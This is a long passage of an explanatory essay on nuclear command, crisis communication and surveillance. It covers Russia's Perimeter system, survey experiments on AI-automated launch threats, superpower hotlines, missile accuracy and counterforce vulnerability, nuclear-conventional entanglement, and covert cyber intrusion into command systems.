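Cyber attacks on command links or equipment faults could satisfy one of the conditions without any explosion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that Russia's central command system periodically went into a neutral mode in which it could not send orders. A few missile units also wrongly reported that they were in "combat mode", although the main system could still prevent an accidental launch. Russian officials denied that control was weakening.

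Perimeter was secret, and an enemy cannot be deterred by a system it does not know about. Barrett's explanation is that the system was meant mainly to convince Russian generals that they did not need to strike pre-emptively or launch on warning, which it could do without the enemy knowing about it. But the secrecy was also risky, because American planners who did not know about Perimeter might have overestimated what a decapitating strike could achieve, or attacked command links without realising what that could set off. Full disclosure would be risky too, since it could help an enemy defeat the system.

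There is no direct evidence that Perimeter has made leaders more patient. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure in 1983, before the system entered service, already required them to wait for explosions before retaliating. Russia's stated policy later shifted towards launch on warning, which suggests that Perimeter has not replaced that more dangerous option. If Russia keeps both, Perimeter reduces the pressure to fire early only to the extent that Russian leaders trust it, and it adds a small risk of error of its own.

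Under pre-delegation, the American alternative, a commander can misuse authority during a crisis even if no bomb has exploded, whereas Perimeter's checks require at least the appearance of a nuclear attack. But a commander in an aircraft may learn things that an operator in a sealed bunker cannot.

### Could automation make threats more believable?

Perimeter was meant to punish an attack, but a government could also automate a launch to support its own aggression, by threatening to use nuclear weapons if anyone resists. The other side may not believe such a threat, because carrying it out against a nuclear power might be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that they can't swerve.

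Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with surveys in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used them. In one variant Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both variants, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

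In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought nuclear use likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent when the threat was explicit, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of accidental use |
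|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Slightly higher, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

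The second and third surveys were harder tests because they left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the first survey, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control, automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or how much respondents supported military spending or nuclear disarmament.

The result for members of Parliament is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people. But they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry out the automated threat, which was the main reason automation was supposed to work. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down before a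 machine. The surveys did not test either explanation.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) presents the findings more simply, saying that automated threats "were more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for both public samples but not for the members of Parliament.

The imagined system is also much more dangerous than Perimeter. It would fire on a sensor report of a conventional attack, without waiting for a nuclear explosion or the loss of Russia's leaders. A false alarm could lead directly to an attack, as in Schelling's second model.

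The surveys measure how people say they would respond to a threat they are told is certain. In a real crisis, a government might doubt that the system existed or that Putin had switched it on. Members of Parliament know more about policy than most voters, but few would take part in such a decision, and none faced consequences for their answers. The experiments suggest that a leader might gain something from automating a launch, but they covered only the side receiving the threat, so they don't show whether any leader would accept the risk of losing control of the launch.

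## Did faster communication between adversaries calm crises?

Faster communication helped governments explain military movements or agree on terms in several crises. But they also used it to make threats, and some left urgent calls unanswered. No published evidence shows that a hotline message ever stopped a nuclear attack.

Some writers blame the telegraph for helping to start a war, usually citing July 1914, when the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar exchanged telegrams as their armies prepared to fight. In *Under the Wire*, a history of telegraphic diplomacy, Nickles argued that the faster pace of disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) blames diplomats' inability to cope with the volume and speed of messages, and notes that the two rulers' telegrams of 29 and 30 July crossed and caused confusion.

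Historians give this argument only partial support. Steury (2004), a CIA historian who reviewed Nickles's book, denied that speed was the problem, because Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after its archduke's assassination to send Serbia an ultimatum. This objection fits the start of the crisis better than the end, since Germany declared war on Russia only four days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. But military timetables also hurried governments in those final days. And telegrams cross when they travel too slowly for each ruler to read the other's latest message before writing.

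### Letters in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bargained largely by letter. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested that Soviet forces could leave Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The table tracks his letter, using times recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* and on the telegram that carried the letter.

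| Washington time, 26 October | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9:43 a.m. | A messenger delivers the letter to the American embassy in Moscow. |
| Noon | The embassy dates its telegram containing an English translation. |
| 6 p.m. | The first section reaches the State Department. |
| 9 p.m. | The last section arrives. |
| 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes the letter to the White House. |

The letter took eleven and a half hours to reach the White House. If the time on the telegram is accurate, translation took little more than two hours, and encoding, sending and decoding the text took most of the rest. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours.

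The delay affected the bargaining. According to Plokhy, Khrushchev wrote the letter expecting an American invasion very soon. When he learned the next morning that none had begun, he decided to ask for more. His new message, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, came before Kennedy had answered the first. Kennedy's advisers then had to guess which of the two conflicting messages represented Soviet policy.

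If the first letter had arrived within an hour, Kennedy would have had most of Friday to accept its terms. But he might not have accepted them, and a faster link would not have stopped Khrushchev from changing his mind.

Both leaders used public broadcasts and the press to save time. Radio Moscow broadcast the demand about Turkey, and the White House gave reporters Kennedy's reply on the evening of 27 October. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, again by radio as well as through diplomatic channels. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* recounts that American monitors, working with British partners, translated the broadcast and sent it to the White House before the official version arrived. Kennedy answered that afternoon "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

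Radio was fast but public, and once the demand about Turkey had been broadcast, America's NATO allies would have seen open agreement to it as giving in to blackmail. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy therefore sent a formal letter accepting Khrushchev's first offer, and had his brother Robert privately assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Dobrynin had no fast, secure line to Moscow. The AwesomeStories website's *The Secret Deal* says he had to call a Western Union bicycle messenger to collect his coded report.

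Improvised channels also made it hard to tell who was speaking for a government. On 26 October a KGB officer in Washington, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed a settlement with the American journalist John Scali. American officials thought the Kremlin was making an offer, but Feklisov later denied that Moscow had told him to make one.

### Why the hotline carried text

Schelling proposed a direct link between the superpowers in 1958, but American diplomats and officers reportedly disliked the idea of the president bypassing them. Opposition faded after the Cuban crisis. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, and the following June the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), their first bilateral arms control agreement.

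The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters, machines that typed out messages sent by wire, rather than the red telephone shown in films. The main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, gives two reasons for choosing text over speech for the hotline. A leader on the telephone is pressed to answer at once and may have misunderstood a remark, while a written message allows time to think. Text was also easier to encrypt, and in the 1960s engineers could hardly encrypt speech securely enough for such conversations. Both sides encrypted their messages with a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

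Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient, whose linguists could preserve the nuances. Khrushchev's letter of about 3,000 words would have taken 45 minutes to send at the teleprinters' speed of 66 words a minute.

The cable was fragile. A Danish bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978. Fax machines, which could also send maps and photographs, replaced the teleprinters in the 1980s. E-mail followed in 2008. Operators still test the link every hour, often with poems or passages about nature, and avoid anything political.

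These upgrades did not prepare the link for nuclear war. Schelling had wanted leaders to be able to agree on limits during a war or end one that had begun by accident. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) quotes the Australian strategist Desmond Ball's 1991 finding that the hotline could not keep Moscow and Washington in contact throughout a nuclear exchange. The main American terminal is in the Pentagon's command centre, an obvious target for a decapitation attack. Such an attack could also stop leaders from agreeing to a ceasefire. Taylor and Bean's *Close Calls* (2022) describes CATALINK, a project to build a portable replacement that several countries could share.

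### What leaders sent

The best evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, because both sides' messages are now public. Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on the morning of 5 June. US defence secretary Robert McNamara then discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon and ordered a connection to the White House.

The two governments exchanged twenty messages in six days, many about their fleets, which were dangerously close to each other in the Mediterranean. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew. Officials ruled the attack an accident. President Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces rushing to the ship were not aimed at the Soviet Union. The hotline suited this kind of message because Johnson could explain the movement while it was happening, and Soviet forces nearby could check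 his explanation against what they saw.

Two days later Kosygin used the line to warn that unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, Soviet action might produce a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the American fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis here. But Kosygin could have made the same threat through an ambassador, and a private warning left Johnson freer to compromise than a public one would have. The fighting stopped that day, partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted.

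Historians whom Miller cites found that the hotline's speed also caused a problem in 1967, when leaders overlooked a key meeting between diplomats because the report of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. Neither side had used the hotline in the tense weeks before the war, when it might have helped prevent it.

Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter said he sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

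The superpowers used the line again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but the most alarming message of that war came through the Soviet embassy. It was a letter, delivered on 24 October, in which Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might intervene alone. American officials raised the alert of their forces worldwide that night and sent their written reply several hours later, because they wanted Moscow to notice the alert first. A faster link could not have prevented a misunderstanding in this case, because the Americans intended the alert itself as a signal.

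This evidence cannot show how often hotlines prevent escalation. American presidents control whether to disclose that the line was used, so the public list of uses may be incomplete. Leaders may also use the line mainly in crises they already want to contain.

### Messages about accidents and alarms

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) required the two superpowers to tell each other immediately about nuclear accidents, unidentified objects on their warning systems and interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A September 1976 protocol provided short codes for such emergencies. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013.

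The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the six codes, each of which stood for a longer text that both sides already held:

- ATOM 111: an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have detonated a nuclear weapon.
- ATOM 222: warning systems have detected unidentified objects.
- ATOM 333: the sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications.
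- ATOM 444: a missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course after a failed launch.
- ATOM 555: the sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants the other side to clarify it.
- ATOM 666: an unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to keep the other side from misreading its actions.

A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to reply urgently with any relevant information it had. The codes work best for an accident whose cause the sender knows. If an American missile went off course, for example, Washington could tell Moscow before Soviet radars detected it.

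Hotlines are much less useful for checking an alarm. The Pentagon estimated that a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes once the president approved it, and that translating an incoming message took about ten. If Moscow sent its answer just as quickly, the exchange would take 20 minutes, even if Soviet officers needed no time to investigate. That would leave ten minutes of a 30-minute ICBM flight in which to decide and launch, and a missile from a nearby submarine would already have landed.

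The answer might also be a lie, since a government that had launched a surprise attack would want its victim to wait. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, leaders were 91 percent sure that an alarm was real. If an innocent government would always deny attacking and an attacker would do so nine times out of ten, a denial would lower the leaders' certainty only to 90 percent. Asking is also dangerous, because it reveals to the other side that the sender may be about to retaliate.

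Officers apparently did not use the hotline during the false alarm of November 1979, because their own sensors let them reject the alarm before Moscow could have answered.

### Notice before a launch

A warning sent before a launch avoids these timing problems. The 1971 agreement required advance notice only of planned missile launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory towards the other superpower. It probably did not cover the missiles launched from a Soviet submarine that caused an American alarm in March 1980, since they landed on Soviet soil.

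A 1988 agreement closed most of this gap. It required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had set up in Washington and Moscow the year before. Staff work there around the clock, so routine notices don't depend on political leaders. A notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch never reached Russia's.

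This channel kept working after relations collapsed over Ukraine. On 20 November 2024 a Kremlin spokesman said that the presidents' secure line was not in use. The next day Russia used the risk reduction channel to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had given 30 minutes' notice and had not been obliged to give any. The warning gave American officers reason to expect a missile that could have carried a nuclear warhead.

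### Shared warning centres

A shared warning centre would let officers of both countries see the same sensor data, so neither would have to rely on the other's word. The United States and Russia tried this once, because they feared that computers which stored years as two digits might fail at the start of 2000 and produce false warnings. Russia suspended cooperation in 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but resumed it before the date change.

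The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999. Russian officers sat beside Americans, monitored data from American warning systems and could call Moscow. The centre closed on 15 January 2000 without facing a serious false alarm, so it showed that such cooperation was possible but not that it would work in a crisis.

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, but it never opened. The two governments first argued about taxes and legal liability. Disputes over missile defence and other matters later left them with little interest in it.

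Shared data would be harder to dismiss than a denial, especially if Russian officers could check it against readings from their own radars. But the country that owns the sensors could withhold or alter the data. If the data suddenly stopped, Russian leaders might also think an attack was being prepared, so a technical fault at the centre could cause a new kind of false alarm.

### Calls that went unanswered

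Other nuclear rivals copied the superpowers' hotlines. India and Pakistan have one line between their foreign ministries and another between their directors of military operations. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, apparently unarmed, into Pakistan. India did not promptly use either line to explain, and acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the hotlines did not contribute to its restraint.

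The military line had mixed results in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director of military operations, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rejected the approach and warned of a severe response. The fighting continued for three more days. On the afternoon of 10 May, the two directors spoke by telephone and agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

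The same line failed when Pakistan wanted to retaliate and worked when both sides were ready to stop. It let them set a precise time for the ceasefire and pass it directly to their forces, which matters when missiles and aircraft are in use. Why the governments became willing to stop is less clear. American officials had also been telephoning both capitals, and President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, but India insisted that it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan.

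The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and later added military channels, but Chinese officials have often declined to talk in a crisis. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

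Contact between the United States and China later improved. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks, and in September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice of an ICBM test over the Pacific. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to prevent escalation.

Chinese officials have argued that reliable emergency channels would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China. If they are right, a hotline could make incidents more frequent even if it made each one less dangerous. That gives Beijing a reason to leave some calls unanswered, although doing so also makes it harder to explain an accident.

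## Has better surveillance made nuclear forces safer or easier to attack?

Better surveillance has done both. In 1961 satellite photographs showed American leaders that the large Soviet missile force they feared did not exist, and later photographs let each superpower check that the other was keeping to arms treaties. But photographs of missile bases also help an enemy target them. Since the 1980s, more accurate missiles and better sensors have made silos easier to destroy and mobile weapons harder to hide. Analysts disagree about whether this makes a disarming first strike possible. Nuclear forces also share satellites and networks with conventional forces, which gives an enemy reasons to attack those systems even in a war that both sides want to keep conventional.

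### Counting missiles from orbit

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. That August an American aircraft caught a capsule of film dropped by a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, with more photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

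The photographs gave Washington good evidence that the Soviet Union could not disarm it. They also made the Soviet force look easy to destroy. During the Berlin crisis that September, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen worked out how a small force of bombers might destroy it in a surprise attack. Nobody could promise Kennedy that the attack would destroy every weapon, and he never ordered it. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Soviet leaders then knew that Washington had seen through their boasts. Many historians think they sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for their weaker nuclear force.

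Satellites later made arms control possible without Soviet consent to inspections. In the 1972 SALT agreements, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Later treaties added inspections on the ground. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they chose.

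Much of the monitoring under New START had stopped before the treaty reached its end date on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The end of the treaty removed the legal limits, the promise not to hide weapons from satellites, and the framework under which inspections could have restarted. Satellite images still show silos, bombers and submarines in port, but not how many warheads a missile carries, and many American and Russian missiles can carry more than they normally do. Each side therefore knows less about how many silos the other could attack at once.

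Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that openness about nuclear weapons contributed to peace between the superpowers. Revealing a conventional war plan helps the enemy defeat it, but a government can display its nuclear missiles with little military risk because no defence can be sure of stopping them all. Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Moscow and let satellites photograph the bases, so both sides had a similar idea of what a war would do to them. But the risk stays low only if the missiles can survive once the enemy knows where they are.

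### The case for a new vulnerability

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that it was becoming much harder for nuclear forces to survive an attack. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, explains that governments have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many. Accurate missiles make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding harder, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

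Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its median miss distance, the distance from the target within which half its warheads land. According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the most advanced American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a median miss distance of 183 metres, and by 2010 the figure was 90 to 120 metres. Engineers have since fitted fuses that adjust the height of the explosion, so that a warhead about to overshoot goes off above the target. This helped about as much as cutting the median miss distance to 60 metres.

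Let *r* be the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and *m* the median miss distance. The chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²).

If *r* is 230 metres, the chance is about 67 percent when *m* is 183 metres, 92 percent when *m* is 120, and almost 100 percent when *m* is 60. Accuracy matters more than yield because *r* grows only with the cube root of yield, so halving *m* raises the chance as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

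The change was greatest for submarines, whose missiles used to be too inaccurate for this task. Lieber and Press calculate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. The table applies those figures to an attack on 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance per warhead | Silos left after one warhead each | After two each | After three each |
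|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (1985) | 182 | 166 | 151 |
| 90% (now) | 20 | 2 | Usually none |

Planners used to think that a third warhead aimed at the same target would be wasted, because a warhead that missed could still explode close enough to destroy or deflect the ones behind it, a problem called fratricide. *Article Review 88*, Ludvik's (2017) assessment of Lieber and Press's work, explains that accuracy removes this problem. If warheads no longer miss, the remaining failures come from missiles that break down, and another missile can replace one that never arrives.

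Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads and explode them in the air, which produces little fallout. Press expects conventional weapons to take over more of the work of a disarming strike, and he thinks the prospect of fewer civilian deaths could make leaders less reluctant to attempt one.

For hidden weapons, the threat is detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Radar satellites, drones and sensors left on the ground can now watch an area for long periods, and computers can search the results for signs of a launcher. Submarines were vulnerable even during the Cold War, despite the old idea that they were not. At times the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and Soviet leaders often did not know how exposed their submarines were. Better missile defences could add to the danger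 by stopping the few missiles that survived a first strike, as in Kent's calculations.

Press concludes that deeper arms cuts could now be dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 silos, each holding one missile with one warhead, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker who fired all 100 missiles would destroy only 50 silos, so equal cuts once left both sides safe. If conventional missiles can also destroy silos, a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets without limiting all the weapons that can destroy them.

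### Would a leader trust the calculation?

In the example with two accurate warheads for each silo, an attacker has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. A third warhead for each silo raises this to 82 percent but brings the total to 600 warheads. Even then, the attacker has nearly a one-in-five chance of missing at least one missile that could destroy a city. These figures assume that warheads fail independently. If all the fuses shared a fault, or the silos were stronger than intelligence reports claimed, many missiles could survive, and no country can test such an attack in advance.

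Mobile missiles make the attacker's problem harder. Suppose an attacker knows a launcher's exact position at the moment of firing, the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead can destroy it from 3 kilometres away. If the warhead takes 10 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres of that position, and the attacker would need at least 5 warheads to cover the area. A 30-minute flight would require at least 45. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, but the attacker would also have to locate every launcher at nearly the same time. Redirecting missiles in flight would help the attacker, but American nuclear missiles generally do not depend on outside signals because an enemy might corrupt them.

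Ludvik accepts that survival is becoming harder for nuclear forces but thinks Lieber and Press may have slightly exaggerated how easy mobile forces are to find. Their study of mobile missiles examined North Korea's road network, and they acknowledge that the results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Because submarines and the methods of hunting them are now highly secret, Lieber and Press rely on evidence of how vulnerable Soviet submarines were during the Cold War, which can't establish how vulnerable submarines are today.

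Defenders can also respond by adding launchers and shelters, using decoys, or feeding false signals to the software that searches for their launchers. Press himself believes that a country can keep a survivable force without launching on warning if it combines hardened weapons with mobile ones. An attacker would then have to hit the silos accurately and hunt down the mobile launchers, and the hunt could reveal the attack. He and the critics therefore disagree mostly about how much effort survival takes, and small nuclear powers are the least able to make that effort.

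The historical record suggests that leaders are cautious about disarming strikes. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered them against small nuclear powers, but that no crisis between such states has ended in one. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. Kennedy similarly did not attack in 1961, even though the Soviet Union had perhaps only 25 ICBM launchers.

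Leaders were cautious about attacking, but they did not accept that they would always be vulnerable. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017), a study based on Cold War archives, found no lasting consensus in either Washington or Moscow that mutual vulnerability would persist. Each government kept trying to escape it with new weapons or strategies. Leaders can also fear an enemy's capabilities more than they trust their own. In the 1970s, Americans worried that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy U.S. missile silos. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), this fear significantly influenced the American decision to build land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then strike Soviet silos.

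Crisis stability depends as much on the victim's estimate of a first strike's chances as on the attacker's. American leaders might never trust a calculation that two of 200 silos would survive, but a Chinese planner who reads the same figure has to consider that they might. Zhang attributes China's nuclear expansion mainly to fears of this kind. Lieber and Press make a stronger case that vulnerability is driving arms programmes than that a disarming strike against a large power would succeed.

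### Satellites that serve two kinds of war

Sensors and communication links can also become targets. Nuclear and conventional forces have become mixed in several ways, which is known as "entanglement". *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples from three countries. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also alert defences against conventional ones. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

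In a conventional war, each side would have good military reasons to attack such systems. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these strikes "incidental attacks" because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect. The attacker may understand this, but the victim sees only that its nuclear warning or communications have begun to fail. Acton and colleagues describe three ways this could lead to escalation.

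| Danger | Conventional attack | What the victim may fear | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis instability | The United States strikes Chinese or Russian radars, command links, submarines or missiles | It will lose its ability to retaliate | Dispersing missiles, nuclear threats or, in extreme cases, limited nuclear use |
| Misinterpreted warning | China or Russia strikes American warning or communication satellites | A nuclear attack is about to follow | Strikes deeper inside the enemy's territory, or nuclear threats |
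| Damage-limitation window | China or Russia strikes the same satellites | It will soon be unable to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons | Acting before that ability is gone |

For example, China might destroy American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defences in the region. The United States would then also be less able to detect nuclear launches, and might conclude that China had attacked the satellites to prepare for one. Cyber operations add a further risk, since a victim may be unable to tell whether code in its network is meant for spying or sabotage.

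The damage-limitation window can create pressure to escalate even when a disarming strike is infeasible. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, says that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of its second-strike capability, now or in the foreseeable future. But the United States plans operations to limit the damage it would suffer, and political leaders may not know how little these would achieve. If they overestimate what surveillance and accuracy can do, they might escalate to preserve an option that would almost certainly fail.

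Separating nuclear and conventional forces would reduce these risks, but each government has reasons not to. China may think that nuclear weapons deter attacks on the conventional missiles mixed in with them, and Russia would have to pay for separate systems. The United States cut backup systems after the Cold War to save money. NATO keeps so few troops in the Baltic states that in a war it would probably have to strike command and warning systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. A larger force there would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would find it provocative.

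Acton recommends first making officers aware that an enemy may have a conventional reason for hitting a satellite, so that they are less likely to assume the worst. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States instead tried to deter conventional attacks on nuclear command and warning systems by threatening a possible nuclear response. Acton calls this threat disproportionate and thinks an enemy might dismiss it as bluster.

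In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject the theory. They argue that it assumes a government must use its nuclear weapons or lose them, which they call a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other choices. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the India-Pakistan rivalry in which attacks or threats involving dual-use weapons led to nuclear use.

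Their first point is a good reply to anyone who thinks nuclear use would follow automatically. But Acton and colleagues also expect a frightened government to disperse its weapons or make threats before firing anything, and they worry that the other side will misread those steps. The historical argument is weaker, because none of those cases included large conventional attacks on a nuclear power's warning satellites or command links. The war in Ukraine is a closer comparison. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and struck bombers that can carry nuclear weapons in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks need not cause nuclear escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow, and they would find the same attack by the United States harder to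 interpret.

### An advantage that cannot be revealed

A victim can at least see that a satellite has stopped working. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a secret cyber intrusion into NC3, because only the intruder knows about it. In their view, wars often happen because two sides disagree about who would win or how much they would lose by fighting. A hidden intrusion restores this disagreement, which nuclear weapons usually reduce.

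Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 20 to each, and one has hidden code in the other's nuclear systems. Nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on the intruder. The intruder believes its code has a 95 percent chance of blocking retaliation, so it puts its expected loss from a war at 5 and stands firm. The victim thinks its missiles will work, so it expects the intruder to back down rather than risk a loss of 100 for a gain of 20, and it stands firm too. If the victim knew about the code, it might compromise, but the intruder cannot reveal the code without allowing the victim to remove it.

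Cyber weapons are especially easy to defeat once the victim knows about them. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to develop, but engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay compare what could happen when a target finds an intrusion, misses one, or mistakenly thinks it has found one.

| | Victim detects nothing | Victim detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Victim believes it has repaired the damage |
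|---|---|---|---|
| **Real intrusion** | Greatest danger of war through miscalculation | Victim may compromise, or fire before it loses more | Balance restored, but the victim now distrusts the intruder |
| **No intrusion** | Stable deterrence | The enemy may gain from a bluff, or the victim may panic | Needless distrust |

The danger is probably greatest between a strong cyber power and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side is more likely to get into the other's systems, and the weaker side is less likely to notice. Russia and the United States have better defences against each other.

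Some evidence suggests that governments want such a capability. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing an American programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy, and although the documents show what planners wanted, they don't show that it would have worked. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay stresses how difficult covert control over NC3 would be.

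American tracking of Soviet submarines gave Washington a similar hidden advantage, and no war followed, so an unrecognised weakness is not enough to cause one. A crisis must also push both sides close to war, and the side with the advantage must trust it. Gartzke and Lindsay think that cyber operations add only slightly to a very small risk of nuclear war, but they consider even that increase important because such a war would do so much harm.

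### Wargames with a cyber weapon

In 2017 the United States began modernising NC3, spending more than $77 billion to replace old analogue equipment with digital systems. Most scholars of the subject thought the resulting cyber vulnerabilities would tempt frightened governments to fire early. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams.

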